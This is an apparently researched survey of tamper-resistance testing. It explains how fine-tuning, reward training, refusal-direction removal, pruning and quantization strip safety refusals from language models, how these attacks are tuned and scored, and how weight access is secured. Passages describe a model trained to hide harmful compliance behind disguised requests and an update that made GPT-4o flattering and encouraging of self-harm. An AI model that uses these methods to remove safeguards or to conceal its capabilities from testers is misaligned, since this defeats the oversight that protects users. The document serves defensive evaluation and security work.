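# Adversarial fine-tuning and tamper-resistance testing by AI developers' safety teams

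## Why safety teams need to alter model weights, and why security rules restrict it

Tamper-resistance testing measures how well an AI model's safeguards hold up when somebody changes the model itself. In most safety tests, a tester types requests and reads the answers. In a tampering test, the tester alters the numbers that make up the model, usually by adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further to strip its safeguards or give it a harmful ability. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. AI developers' safety teams, academic groups and government institutes all run such tests. The tests are easy to arrange for a model that anyone can download but much harder for a closed commercial model, because the access a tester needs would also let a person steal the model.

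### Weights, gradients and refusals

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer converts the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights encode what the model learned in training, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains. The largest models' weights take up terabytes of storage, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect weights from theft. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint and knows the model's basic structure can run and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

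Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, a program gives the model an example and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the desired answer a low probability. The program then calculates how much the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next example.

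A toy model with a single weight, *w*, shows the arithmetic. Suppose it can begin its answer to a harmful request only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the probability of "Sorry" is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When *w* is −0.4, that probability is about 40%. The trainer wants a refusal, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Sorry", and its slope is 0.40 − 1, or −0.60. Because the slope is negative, raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the program adds 0.30 to *w*, bringing *w* to −0.10 and the chance of a refusal to about 47%. About forty more steps would raise the chance of a refusal to roughly 95%.

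An attacker can run the same procedure, changing only the example so that "Sure" is the desired answer. Starting from −0.10, one step lowers the chance of a refusal back to about 42%.

Real refusal training does this to billions of weights at once, over whole answers. *Antibody* (2026), a proposed defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' behalf, gives a typical example of the data, pairing a question about making a bomb with the reply "Sorry, I cannot help you". Training on the same question with a helpful answer pushes the weights the other way.

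Fine-tuning is training of this sort applied to an existing model, generally with far less data than the original training took. In a common shortcut known as LoRA, the trainer leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the large matrix it corrects. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it with an inner width of 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are easy to share, but an adapter is useless without the model it was made for.

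Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge and may leave the knowledge itself in place. Models learn a great deal that bears on harmful tasks from their initial training text, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns chiefly that if a safeguard leaves that knowledge intact, an attacker may be able to draw it out without any fine-tuning. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals still can't obtain it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge and one that merely no longer shows it can give identical answers to every prompt a tester thinks of. One way to tell them apart is to train each a little further, since hidden knowledge should come back sooner than knowledge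 the model must learn afresh.

### How an attacker comes to change the weights

The simplest case is an open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by doing this. Closed models usually run behind separate filters that check inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. They can also fine-tune away the safeguards in the weights, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer also cannot take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot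 do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

They also concede that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the most a defence can do is make this burdensome. If they are right, a tampering test should measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard rather than whether it can be broken.

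An attacker who steals a model's weights gains the same powers over it, even if its developer never meant to release it. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. RAND lists 38 ways to obtain weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and notes that attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. A thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of that class.

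An attacker can also change a model's weights without having a copy of them, by paying for a fine-tuning service. *Surgery* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on it, and the customer uses the result through an API (a connection that carries requests and answers). The altered weights stay on the provider's machines, so an attacker can change them only through the dataset. A dataset may also cause damage by accident, since it can contain harmful examples that nobody included on purpose.

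When customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own service, the provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model and filter its output, but these checks can fail together. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's service that got past all four. The harmful examples were written in a code that the model had first learned from harmless text. The model still refused harmful requests in plain English, so it looked safe when tested that way. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the survey also covers work in which fine-tuning attacks succeeded almost completely on nearly all the models tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even when only a very small share of the uploaded data was harmful.

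### What a test of the released version leaves out

Suppose a safety team tests only the product that customers see. It sends thousands of harmful requests, and the model refuses nearly all of them. This is useful evidence of how the model responds to customers. If the company sells fine-tuning, the team can also upload harmful datasets, as a hostile customer would, and see what gets through. The team then faces the same interface and the same checks as the attacker.

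Evaluators can learn very little from the result about what somebody who has the weights could do. That person can run the model without the filters that stopped some of the requests, and the refusals that stopped the rest came from training, which more training can reverse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that testing inputs and outputs does not allow an auditor to assess the risks of a modified model. The institute therefore considers it crucial that, before an open release, evaluators run worst-case tests in which they fine-tune the model as an adversary would. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss.

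A developer can test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request, to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. But this test doesn't measure how much effort an attacker would need to remove the refusals, and it may understate the danger if an attacker could use additional data to teach the model something new.

The institute's advice concerns open releases, but it can be extended to closed models because a stolen closed model is, for practical purposes, an open-weight model that its developer didn't choose to publish. The case for tampering tests on closed models therefore depends on how likely theft is, and a company with great confidence in its security could reasonably give them lower priority. But the absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, because RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers, including state agencies, go on for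 years before anyone discovers them. And a developer that waits to run the tests until it discovers a theft will learn what the thief can do with the model too late to change it.

### RAND's security levels

The likelihood of theft depends on the attacker and the defenses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and grouped attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one class.

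| Level | Attack that the system should stop | Who might attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; people who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
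| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but says of an SL5 system only that someone could plausibly claim it does. It lists concrete measures for each level as a benchmark for security teams and states that they are not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

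In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. RAND's security levels have since become widely used terms, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

For a safety team, the important boundary is between SL2 and SL3, because SL3 is the first level meant to guard against theft by the developer's own staff. At SL2, the full development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to another server for an experiment as long as each copy meets the same security requirements. A researcher can therefore easily run an adversarial fine-tuning experiment, which involves loading a checkpoint, training it on hostile data, saving the result and testing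 it.

SL3 rules this out by letting authorised users work with the weights only through a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. Nobody gets direct read access to any copy, however trusted they are, because RAND reasons that anyone who can read the weights can trivially copy them. Blocking copy commands isn't enough, since a user could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a program that returns the single weight at a given position. RAND suggests three ways to meet the rule: interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, machines that limit how much data can leave, and isolated rooms. Making a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people each time, including a senior executive.

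In a note to the rule, RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, "including popular software for debugging and interpretability research" (the study of a model's internal workings), satisfy none of the three alternatives because they provide full access to the weights. The note does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, but the usual method gives full access even more clearly, since the researcher starts with one checkpoint and produces a second. Thiergart and colleagues list both fine-tuning and interpretability among the kinds of work that need direct access to the weights.

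RAND's experts disagreed about how strictly to limit access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for both adversarial testing and restricted access to model weights. It covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the chairs who led its drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers who sign it agree to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and fine-tuning attacks are one of the two examples it gives. They also agree to match the skill of the misusers they are worried about and to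 give evaluators adequate access, which may include gradients, internal activations and a helpful-only model. In a later appendix on unreleased weights, signatories agree to harden every interface to the weights, for instance by limiting the output rate, and to minimize the number of people with non-hardened access.

The Code requires signatories to consider the security risks that deeper access for evaluators can create, and to put "appropriate security measures" in place. It leaves the developer to decide what those measures would be for a fine-tuning attack, where the evaluator's task is to change the weights.

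A tester standing in for someone who has stolen a model's weights needs to be able to train the model on any data, by any method, as many times as necessary. The security team wants to prevent anyone, including the tester, from having that freedom. The practical question is whether a developer can learn what an attacker could do with its weights without giving its own researchers a copy they could take with them.

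## Ways of altering weights and the access each one needs

Tampering changes a model's weights, but a person can do it without seeing them. Customers of a fine-tuning service do this when they upload a dataset. Whether another attack can work without the attacker seeing the weights depends on what information about the model it uses.

### Five kinds of information about a model

Security researchers usually distinguish two kinds of access. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, define black-box access as the ability to send prompts and observe outputs, and white-box access as possession of the weights and the model's internal states. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also covers attackers who can only insert examples into the training data and attackers who publish a tampered adapter for others to load.

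Some kinds of internal information reveal much more about the weights than others, so white-box access is too broad a category for preventing theft. It helps to separate five kinds of information. Sampled text is the answers the model writes. Output probabilities are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Gradients show how the loss would change with each weight. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model calculates between the prompt and the answer. The raw weights are the model itself.

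The minimum access an attack needs is the information its own calculations must use, not counting what is needed just to run the model. The person directing the attack may see much less than this if a machine that holds the weights does the calculations.

### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A program calculates the gradient of the loss on each answer and uses it to adjust the weights, producing a new checkpoint of the same size. The method requires gradients, and the dataset can be very small. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that broke the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed model that is now obsolete, with as few as ten examples.

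Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 altered versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction-following data caused most of these increases. Cao and colleagues used adapters to train 21 versions of the seven main models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and refusals weakened in all 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had no such effect, although the mathematics problems weakened refusals in one model. A filter that screens customers' uploads for harmful content would find nothing to flag in any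 of these datasets.

Cao and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the models. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the altered versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The information that a request was harmful was still present, but less of it reached the point where the model starts its answer. Cao and colleagues note that a probe shows what the activations contain, not how the model uses them. Still, the results suggest that refusal depends on a fairly narrow connection, which an attacker might be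 able to cut directly.

### Rewarding compliance

Reinforcement learning needs harmful requests but no answers to them. The model writes several answers to each request, and a judge, usually another language model, scores them for compliance. The training program then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model complies in one answer out of eight, and the judge gives that answer 1 and each refusal 0. The average is 0.125, so in the simplest version of the method the update multiplies the compliant answer's gradient by 0.875 and each refusal's by −0.125. If all eight answers are refusals, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing. The attack therefore works only if the model occasionally complies or the judge gives partial credit. The program computes the update from the sampled text, the probabilities of the sampled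 tokens, and gradients.

Reinforcement learning can remove safeguards with almost no data, because nobody has to write harmful answers for the model to learn from. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, did it with a single unlabelled prompt. Microsoft (2026) gives an example in which training gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, on one request for fake news made it more permissive in every category of a standard set of harmful requests. At OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded the larger model for compliance and, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report refusal rates near 0% with general abilities intact. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three small models and finds that reinforcement learning made them more harmful and damaged their abilities less.

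An attacker can also use rewards to hide the change. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain wording. Within 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%. The share for plain requests barely rose, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that the refusals were intact.

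When attackers use reinforcement learning to remove refusals, the usual judge rewards compliance and doesn't check whether the answers are correct. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a model trained to give subtly wrong answers once its refusals are removed. Reinforcement learning removed the refusals and reached a high reward, but more than half of the answers had fatal flaws.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each produce an adapter instead of a new checkpoint. Training then requires gradients only for the adapter's weights, and the attacker gets a small file to load on top of the original model.

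Testing only with adapters may understate the danger. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same three instruction datasets using adapters and full fine-tuning, though with different training settings. The model complied with 34–59% of harmful requests after adapter training and 54–84% after full fine-tuning.

### Changing activations while the model runs

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In a small model the list might have 4,096 entries, which makes it a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Moving the point in a particular direction can change a particular aspect of the output.

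Anyone who controls the software that runs the model can alter its activations during a run. The attacker supplies a vector, and the software adds or subtracts it at chosen layers, which changes the model's answers but not its weights. Some attackers calculate the vector from activations alone. Others use gradients to search for the change that makes a harmful answer most likely, either in the residual stream or in the embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. Che and colleagues count all of these as tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack on the embeddings alongside eight kinds of fine-tuning.

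The best-known vector of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations over each set, at each layer and each formatting token between the instruction and the answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then chose the resulting vector that worked best on further instructions. This vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction, *r*.

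They removed *r* from the residual stream at every layer and token to find out what it does. If *x* is the list of activations, then *r*ᵀ*x*, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far *x* extends along *r*. Replacing *x* with *x* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*x*) leaves nothing along *r*. The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding *r* had the opposite effect. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

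The attack needs no gradients or harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that it costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, but scores on a truthfulness test fell. The attack succeeded on 78–84% of 159 harmful requests with three Qwen models. With three Llama 2 models, it succeeded on only 4–23% when the developer's default instructions were included, but on 61–80% without them. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave those instructions out. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or closed models.

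Later researchers found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to write hate speech or to answer a question that lacks necessary details. Many of the directions differed substantially, but adding any one of them made the models refuse more in much the same way. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% for kinds unrelated to safety. *WRDO* (2026) argues that averaging requests about malware, disinformation and privacy blurs the direction, and proposes giving each request its own coefficient.

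It is also unclear whether newer models resist the attack better. The developer of one public tool reported that removing a direction, an edit informally called "abliteration", works badly on the latest generation. Young (2026) tested this on five pairs of older and newer models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* After the edit, the newer model's refusal rate on 972 harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's to 37 points higher, depending on the pair and the variant of the edit. Young concludes that a model's generation alone does not determine how well it resists.

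### How much the edit needs to know about the weights

Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent. Several of a model's matrices write their results into the residual stream, and for each such matrix *W* they substituted

*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

In the models they studied, this is equivalent to removing *r* from the activations at run time. They present it as an attack by someone who has the weights. The following argument, which is original to this report, shows that the person directing the attack doesn't need the weights.

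Let *W* be a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, and let *r* be a column vector of *m* numbers with length one. The product *r*ᵀ*W* is a row of *n* numbers showing how much each of the matrix's *n* inputs contributes to the output along *r*. Multiplying *r* by that row gives a rank-one matrix the size of *W*, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Subtracting this matrix from *W* gives *W*′, whose output has no component along *r*, because *r*ᵀ*W*′ = *r*ᵀ*W* − (*r*ᵀ*r*)(*r*ᵀ*W*) and *r*ᵀ*r* = 1.

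For example, let the rows of *W* be (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let *r* be (0.6, 0.8). Then *r*ᵀ*W* is (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or (3, 2). Multiplying *r* by this row gives a matrix with rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). Subtracting it from *W* leaves rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). The new matrix's output is always a multiple of (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to *r*.

An adapter adds the product of a tall, thin matrix *B* and a short, wide matrix *A* to the weight matrix *W*. Setting *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W* reproduces the edit exactly, with an inner width of one. The vector *r* comes from activations, so *r*ᵀ*W* is the only information about *W* needed to make the edit. If *W* is square with 4,096 rows, *r*ᵀ*W* contains 4,096 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

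A server that holds the weights can therefore perform every step. It runs both sets of instructions, averages the activations, calculates *r* and then *r*ᵀ*W* for each matrix, loads the adapters, and returns only the altered model's answers. If it makes the change at run time, it can skip calculating *r*ᵀ*W* and instead subtract the part along *r* from each matrix's output.

The server should not return *r*ᵀ*W*, however, especially if testers can choose *r*. A tester who submitted a vector with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else would get back the first row of *W*, and one such request for each of the 4,096 rows would yield the entire matrix. Returning many activations carries a similar risk, because a matrix multiplies every input in the same way, and anyone who sees enough inputs and their matching outputs can solve for its entries.

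Several variants also fit in adapters. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) targets refusals of harmless requests. It takes a "false refusal" vector, subtracts a chosen fraction of its overlap with the true refusal vector, and removes the remainder from the model. Removing this single vector from a matrix is still a rank-one change. Removing four directions at right angles to one another requires an adapter of width four and four rows of information about each matrix. Young kept every edit in an adapter during the search for the best version. Some of those edits also restore each row of *W* to its original length to limit side effects. Exact rescaling generally isn't a low-rank change, so the tool approximated it with adapters of width three or six.

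The edit and the run-time change have different effects in some models. Gemma and OLMo models rescale each entry of a matrix's output before adding it to the residual stream. As Young notes, part of the removed direction still reaches the stream. Subtracting *r* from the residual stream itself would avoid this, so on these models a server that can change activations could run a stronger attack than one that can only load this adapter.

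Young also tested arbitrary-rank ablation, which fits an adapter of width 50 to each matrix without looking for a direction. The adapter makes the matrix's outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while leaving the harmless outputs alone. The fit is calculated mainly from the matrix's inputs and outputs, which are activations, so a server could run this attack too.

### Pruning

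Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing but for little else. They scored every weight on two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary requests with useful answers, and tried two scoring formulas. The first takes the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The second multiplies the size of the weight by the overall size of the activations it acts on. For example, if three weights in one row of a weight matrix are 2.0, −0.5 and 0.1, and their activations have sizes 0.1, 3 and 4, the second formula gives scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, so the second weight scores highest although the first is four times as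 large.

Wei and colleagues then ranked the scores within each row and zeroed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. These were about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models. Removing them raised the attack's success rate from zero to over 90% and only mildly reduced general ability.

This pruning attack needs the raw weights because each score is calculated from one. The resulting change generally won't fit in a low-rank adapter, because 3% of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is about 500,000 scattered entries. But a server could do all the scoring and sorting, since both are fixed procedures. The tester would only have to supply the two sets of examples, choose the percentages and read the pruned model's answers. The server would have to withhold the list of pruned positions, because each list shows which weights in a row scored higher than others. By varying the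 examples, a tester could change the activation sizes and, over many lists, work out the weights' relative magnitudes.

Pruning can also remove low-rank components or whole neurons instead of individual weights. Wei and colleagues also removed low-rank components of each matrix, about 2.5% of the total, and note that an adapter can make this change. To locate safety-critical neurons, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use a method called TwinBreak, which runs pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one harmless, and compares each neuron's output. A neuron here is one of the outputs of certain matrices in a layer. The method removes the neurons whose outputs differ most. This comparison uses only activations, and *NeuroStrike* (2025) switches neurons off while the model runs, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the weights.

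Inspecting the weights is harder to delegate to a server than ranking them. A researcher inventing a pruning rule may need to plot the weights, look for patterns and try new formulas. That means running the researcher's own code on the weights, and such code could also copy them. RAND gives the example of a program that returns the weight at a requested position. A fixed program, by contrast, can read every weight without much risk as long as its output reveals little.

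### Merging and quantization

Casper and colleagues list merging and quantization among the changes known to impair safety, and say that researchers have not yet studied them adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Merging combines two models of the same design, typically by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. An attacker could average a model that refuses with one that doesn't. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a related technique that fine-tunes a model in two opposite ways and uses the difference between the two sets of weights to change the original. The technique is meant to make models refuse selectively, but reversing the sign of the difference should push a model towards compliance.

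Merging two complete checkpoints requires the raw weights of both. But if the changes are stored as adapters for the same model, a program can combine the adapters without reading the model's weights. For example, it can combine two adapters of width 8 into one of width 16.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. Each weight is rounded to the nearest of a few permitted values, such as 16 values for four bits. People mostly do this to run models on cheaper hardware, but the rounding can accidentally undo a safeguard. Suppose that unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the permitted values are a tenth apart. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. Che and colleagues cite work showing that unlearning can fail under quantization. Rounding requires access to the raw weights, but a server can easily do it for the tester, who has little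 to specify beyond the number of bits.

Casper and colleagues also list distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers. The attacker needs only sampled text, but distillation leaves the first model unchanged, so it can't show how that model's safeguards respond to tampering.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the minimum access needed to alter the weights with each method. A tester also needs sampled text from the altered model to judge the result, and may want output probabilities to check for damage. Young, for example, measured how far each edit shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless requests.

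| Method | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, harmful data | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Gradient of the loss on each answer | New checkpoint | Gradients |
| Supervised fine-tuning, harmless data | Ordinary requests with answers | Gradient of the loss on each answer | New checkpoint | Gradients |
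| Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance | Harmful requests and a judge | Scores for sampled answers; gradients of their probabilities | New checkpoint | Sampled text, output probabilities and gradients |
| Adapter training | Data for any of the methods above | Gradients for the adapter only | Small file of added weights | Gradients for the adapter; for reinforcement learning, also sampled text and output probabilities |
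| Removal of a refusal direction | Harmful and harmless requests | Difference between average activations, *r*; then *r*ᵀ*W* for each matrix | Rank-one change to each matrix | Activations and *r*ᵀ*W* |
| Pruning of neurons | Matched harmful and harmless requests | Difference in each neuron's output | List of neurons to switch off | Activations |
| Pruning of single weights | Refused harmful requests; answered ordinary ones | Score for every weight, ranked within rows | Checkpoint with some weights at zero | Raw weights, plus gradients or activations |
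| Merging | Two models of the same design | Weighted sum of matching weights | One combined model | Raw weights, or only the adapters if both fit the same model |
| Quantization | A number of bits | Rounded value of every weight | Smaller, coarser checkpoint | Raw weights |
| Changes to activations at run time | A vector, or examples from which to find one | Sum or difference at chosen layers | Altered answers; same weights | Activations, with permission to change them; gradients if the attacker searches for the vector |

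In principle, a server could run every method in the table without showing testers the weights, but attackers who have the weights can invent others. The public tool that Young used had made arbitrary-rank ablation its default before anyone published an evaluation of it. A server that offered only the 2024 edit couldn't have run this newer attack. Testers could have run it on a server that let them compute with activations and load their own adapters, but that access would also have given them more ways to extract information about the weights.

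## How a tamper-resistance test is designed and scored

Enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a tamper-resistance test has to limit how hard the simulated attacker may try. The tester sets this limit, chooses the attacks, looks for the most effective settings for each one, and measures what the altered model will do and what it can do. Each of these choices can change the verdict on a defence.

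### The attacker's budget

The attacker's budget covers data, training steps, computing power and skill. Data are the harmful examples or technical texts the attacker can obtain. Computing power is the machine time all the training steps take. Skill is the hardest to measure because it includes knowing which attack to try and noticing when a training run has gone wrong.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe their attack budget in unusual detail. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data that excluded text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models that material. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. They found no earlier test on a language model with at least a billion weights that used as many steps or as many different examples.

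The right budget depends on the attacker. A test before an open release should cover everyone from hobbyists to well-funded groups, and OpenAI assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker when it tested gpt-oss. A small budget makes little sense for a closed model, because a group that can steal well-secured weights can probably also afford a long training run and the experts to run it.

Testing a safeguard with a small attack dataset can make it look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and then with 3,000, trying 70 combinations of settings each time. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the best attacks scored about 0.63 with the small dataset and about 0.7 with the large one.

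### Choosing the attacks and tuning them

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace incompatible tests with a common one. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Two of the attacks train on harmless text, one by full fine-tuning and one with an adapter, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Two more use the same two methods with harmful examples, and another uses harmful examples in French. Three use "jailbreak-tuning", in which the attacker adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when the phrase or framing appears. The ninth searches for changes to the prompt's embeddings and does not alter the model's weights.

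Five of the 21 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence built in. ReFAT trains the model while simulating the removal of its refusal direction. Circuit Breaking disrupts the internal activity that harmful requests produce, and Triplet extends it with a different training objective. LAT trains the model under adversarial changes to its activations. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe after them. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights released by each defence's developers, so they did not risk reimplementing a defence incorrectly.

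An attack can fail because the tester chose poor settings. The model may keep refusing if the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is too low, or stop producing sensible text if it is too high. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using a program called Optuna that picks each new combination of settings based on earlier results. Optuna varied the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the format of the requests and, for adapters, their width. With eight fine-tuning attacks and 21 models, this came to 6,720 training runs, which helps explain why none of the models is large.

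The embedding attack had no such search, because one run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Its effects on models with 7 to 8 billion weights were comparatively mild, which may be due as much to the missing search as to the attack itself.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* illustrates how much it can matter to search for the best version of an attack. The attack removed refusal directions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The 96 versions tested differed in the layer they targeted and the strength of the edit. A single version chosen at random got harmful answers to 4% of requests, so a tester who tried only that one would have concluded that the defence worked. The version that had worked best on a separate set of requests got 58%. The best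 ten together got 70%, and all 96 got 73%, counting a request as answered if any version succeeded.

A fair comparison should tune the defences' settings too. TamperBench can run the same kind of search for a defence, scoring each candidate configuration by how harmful the model is after an attack.

### Measuring harm and ability

To measure harm, Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge. The judge records whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer was, though a convincing answer can be incorrect. These ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1.

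Testers also need to measure the altered model's general ability, because a model that agrees to every request but can't carry any out is useless to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues picked whichever attack settings gave the highest harm score. Judged by that score alone, full fine-tuning of the ReFAT model would have looked very successful, but it cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, from about 40% to 0%.

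They therefore discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% and reported the most harmful of the rest. Relaxing the limit to 20% raised the harm scores, by a large margin for three of the Qwen3 models and for Triplet. The program searched only for harm, and they applied the limit afterwards. Some of the 40 trials probably used settings that wrecked the model, and an attacker who searched for harm and ability together might do better.

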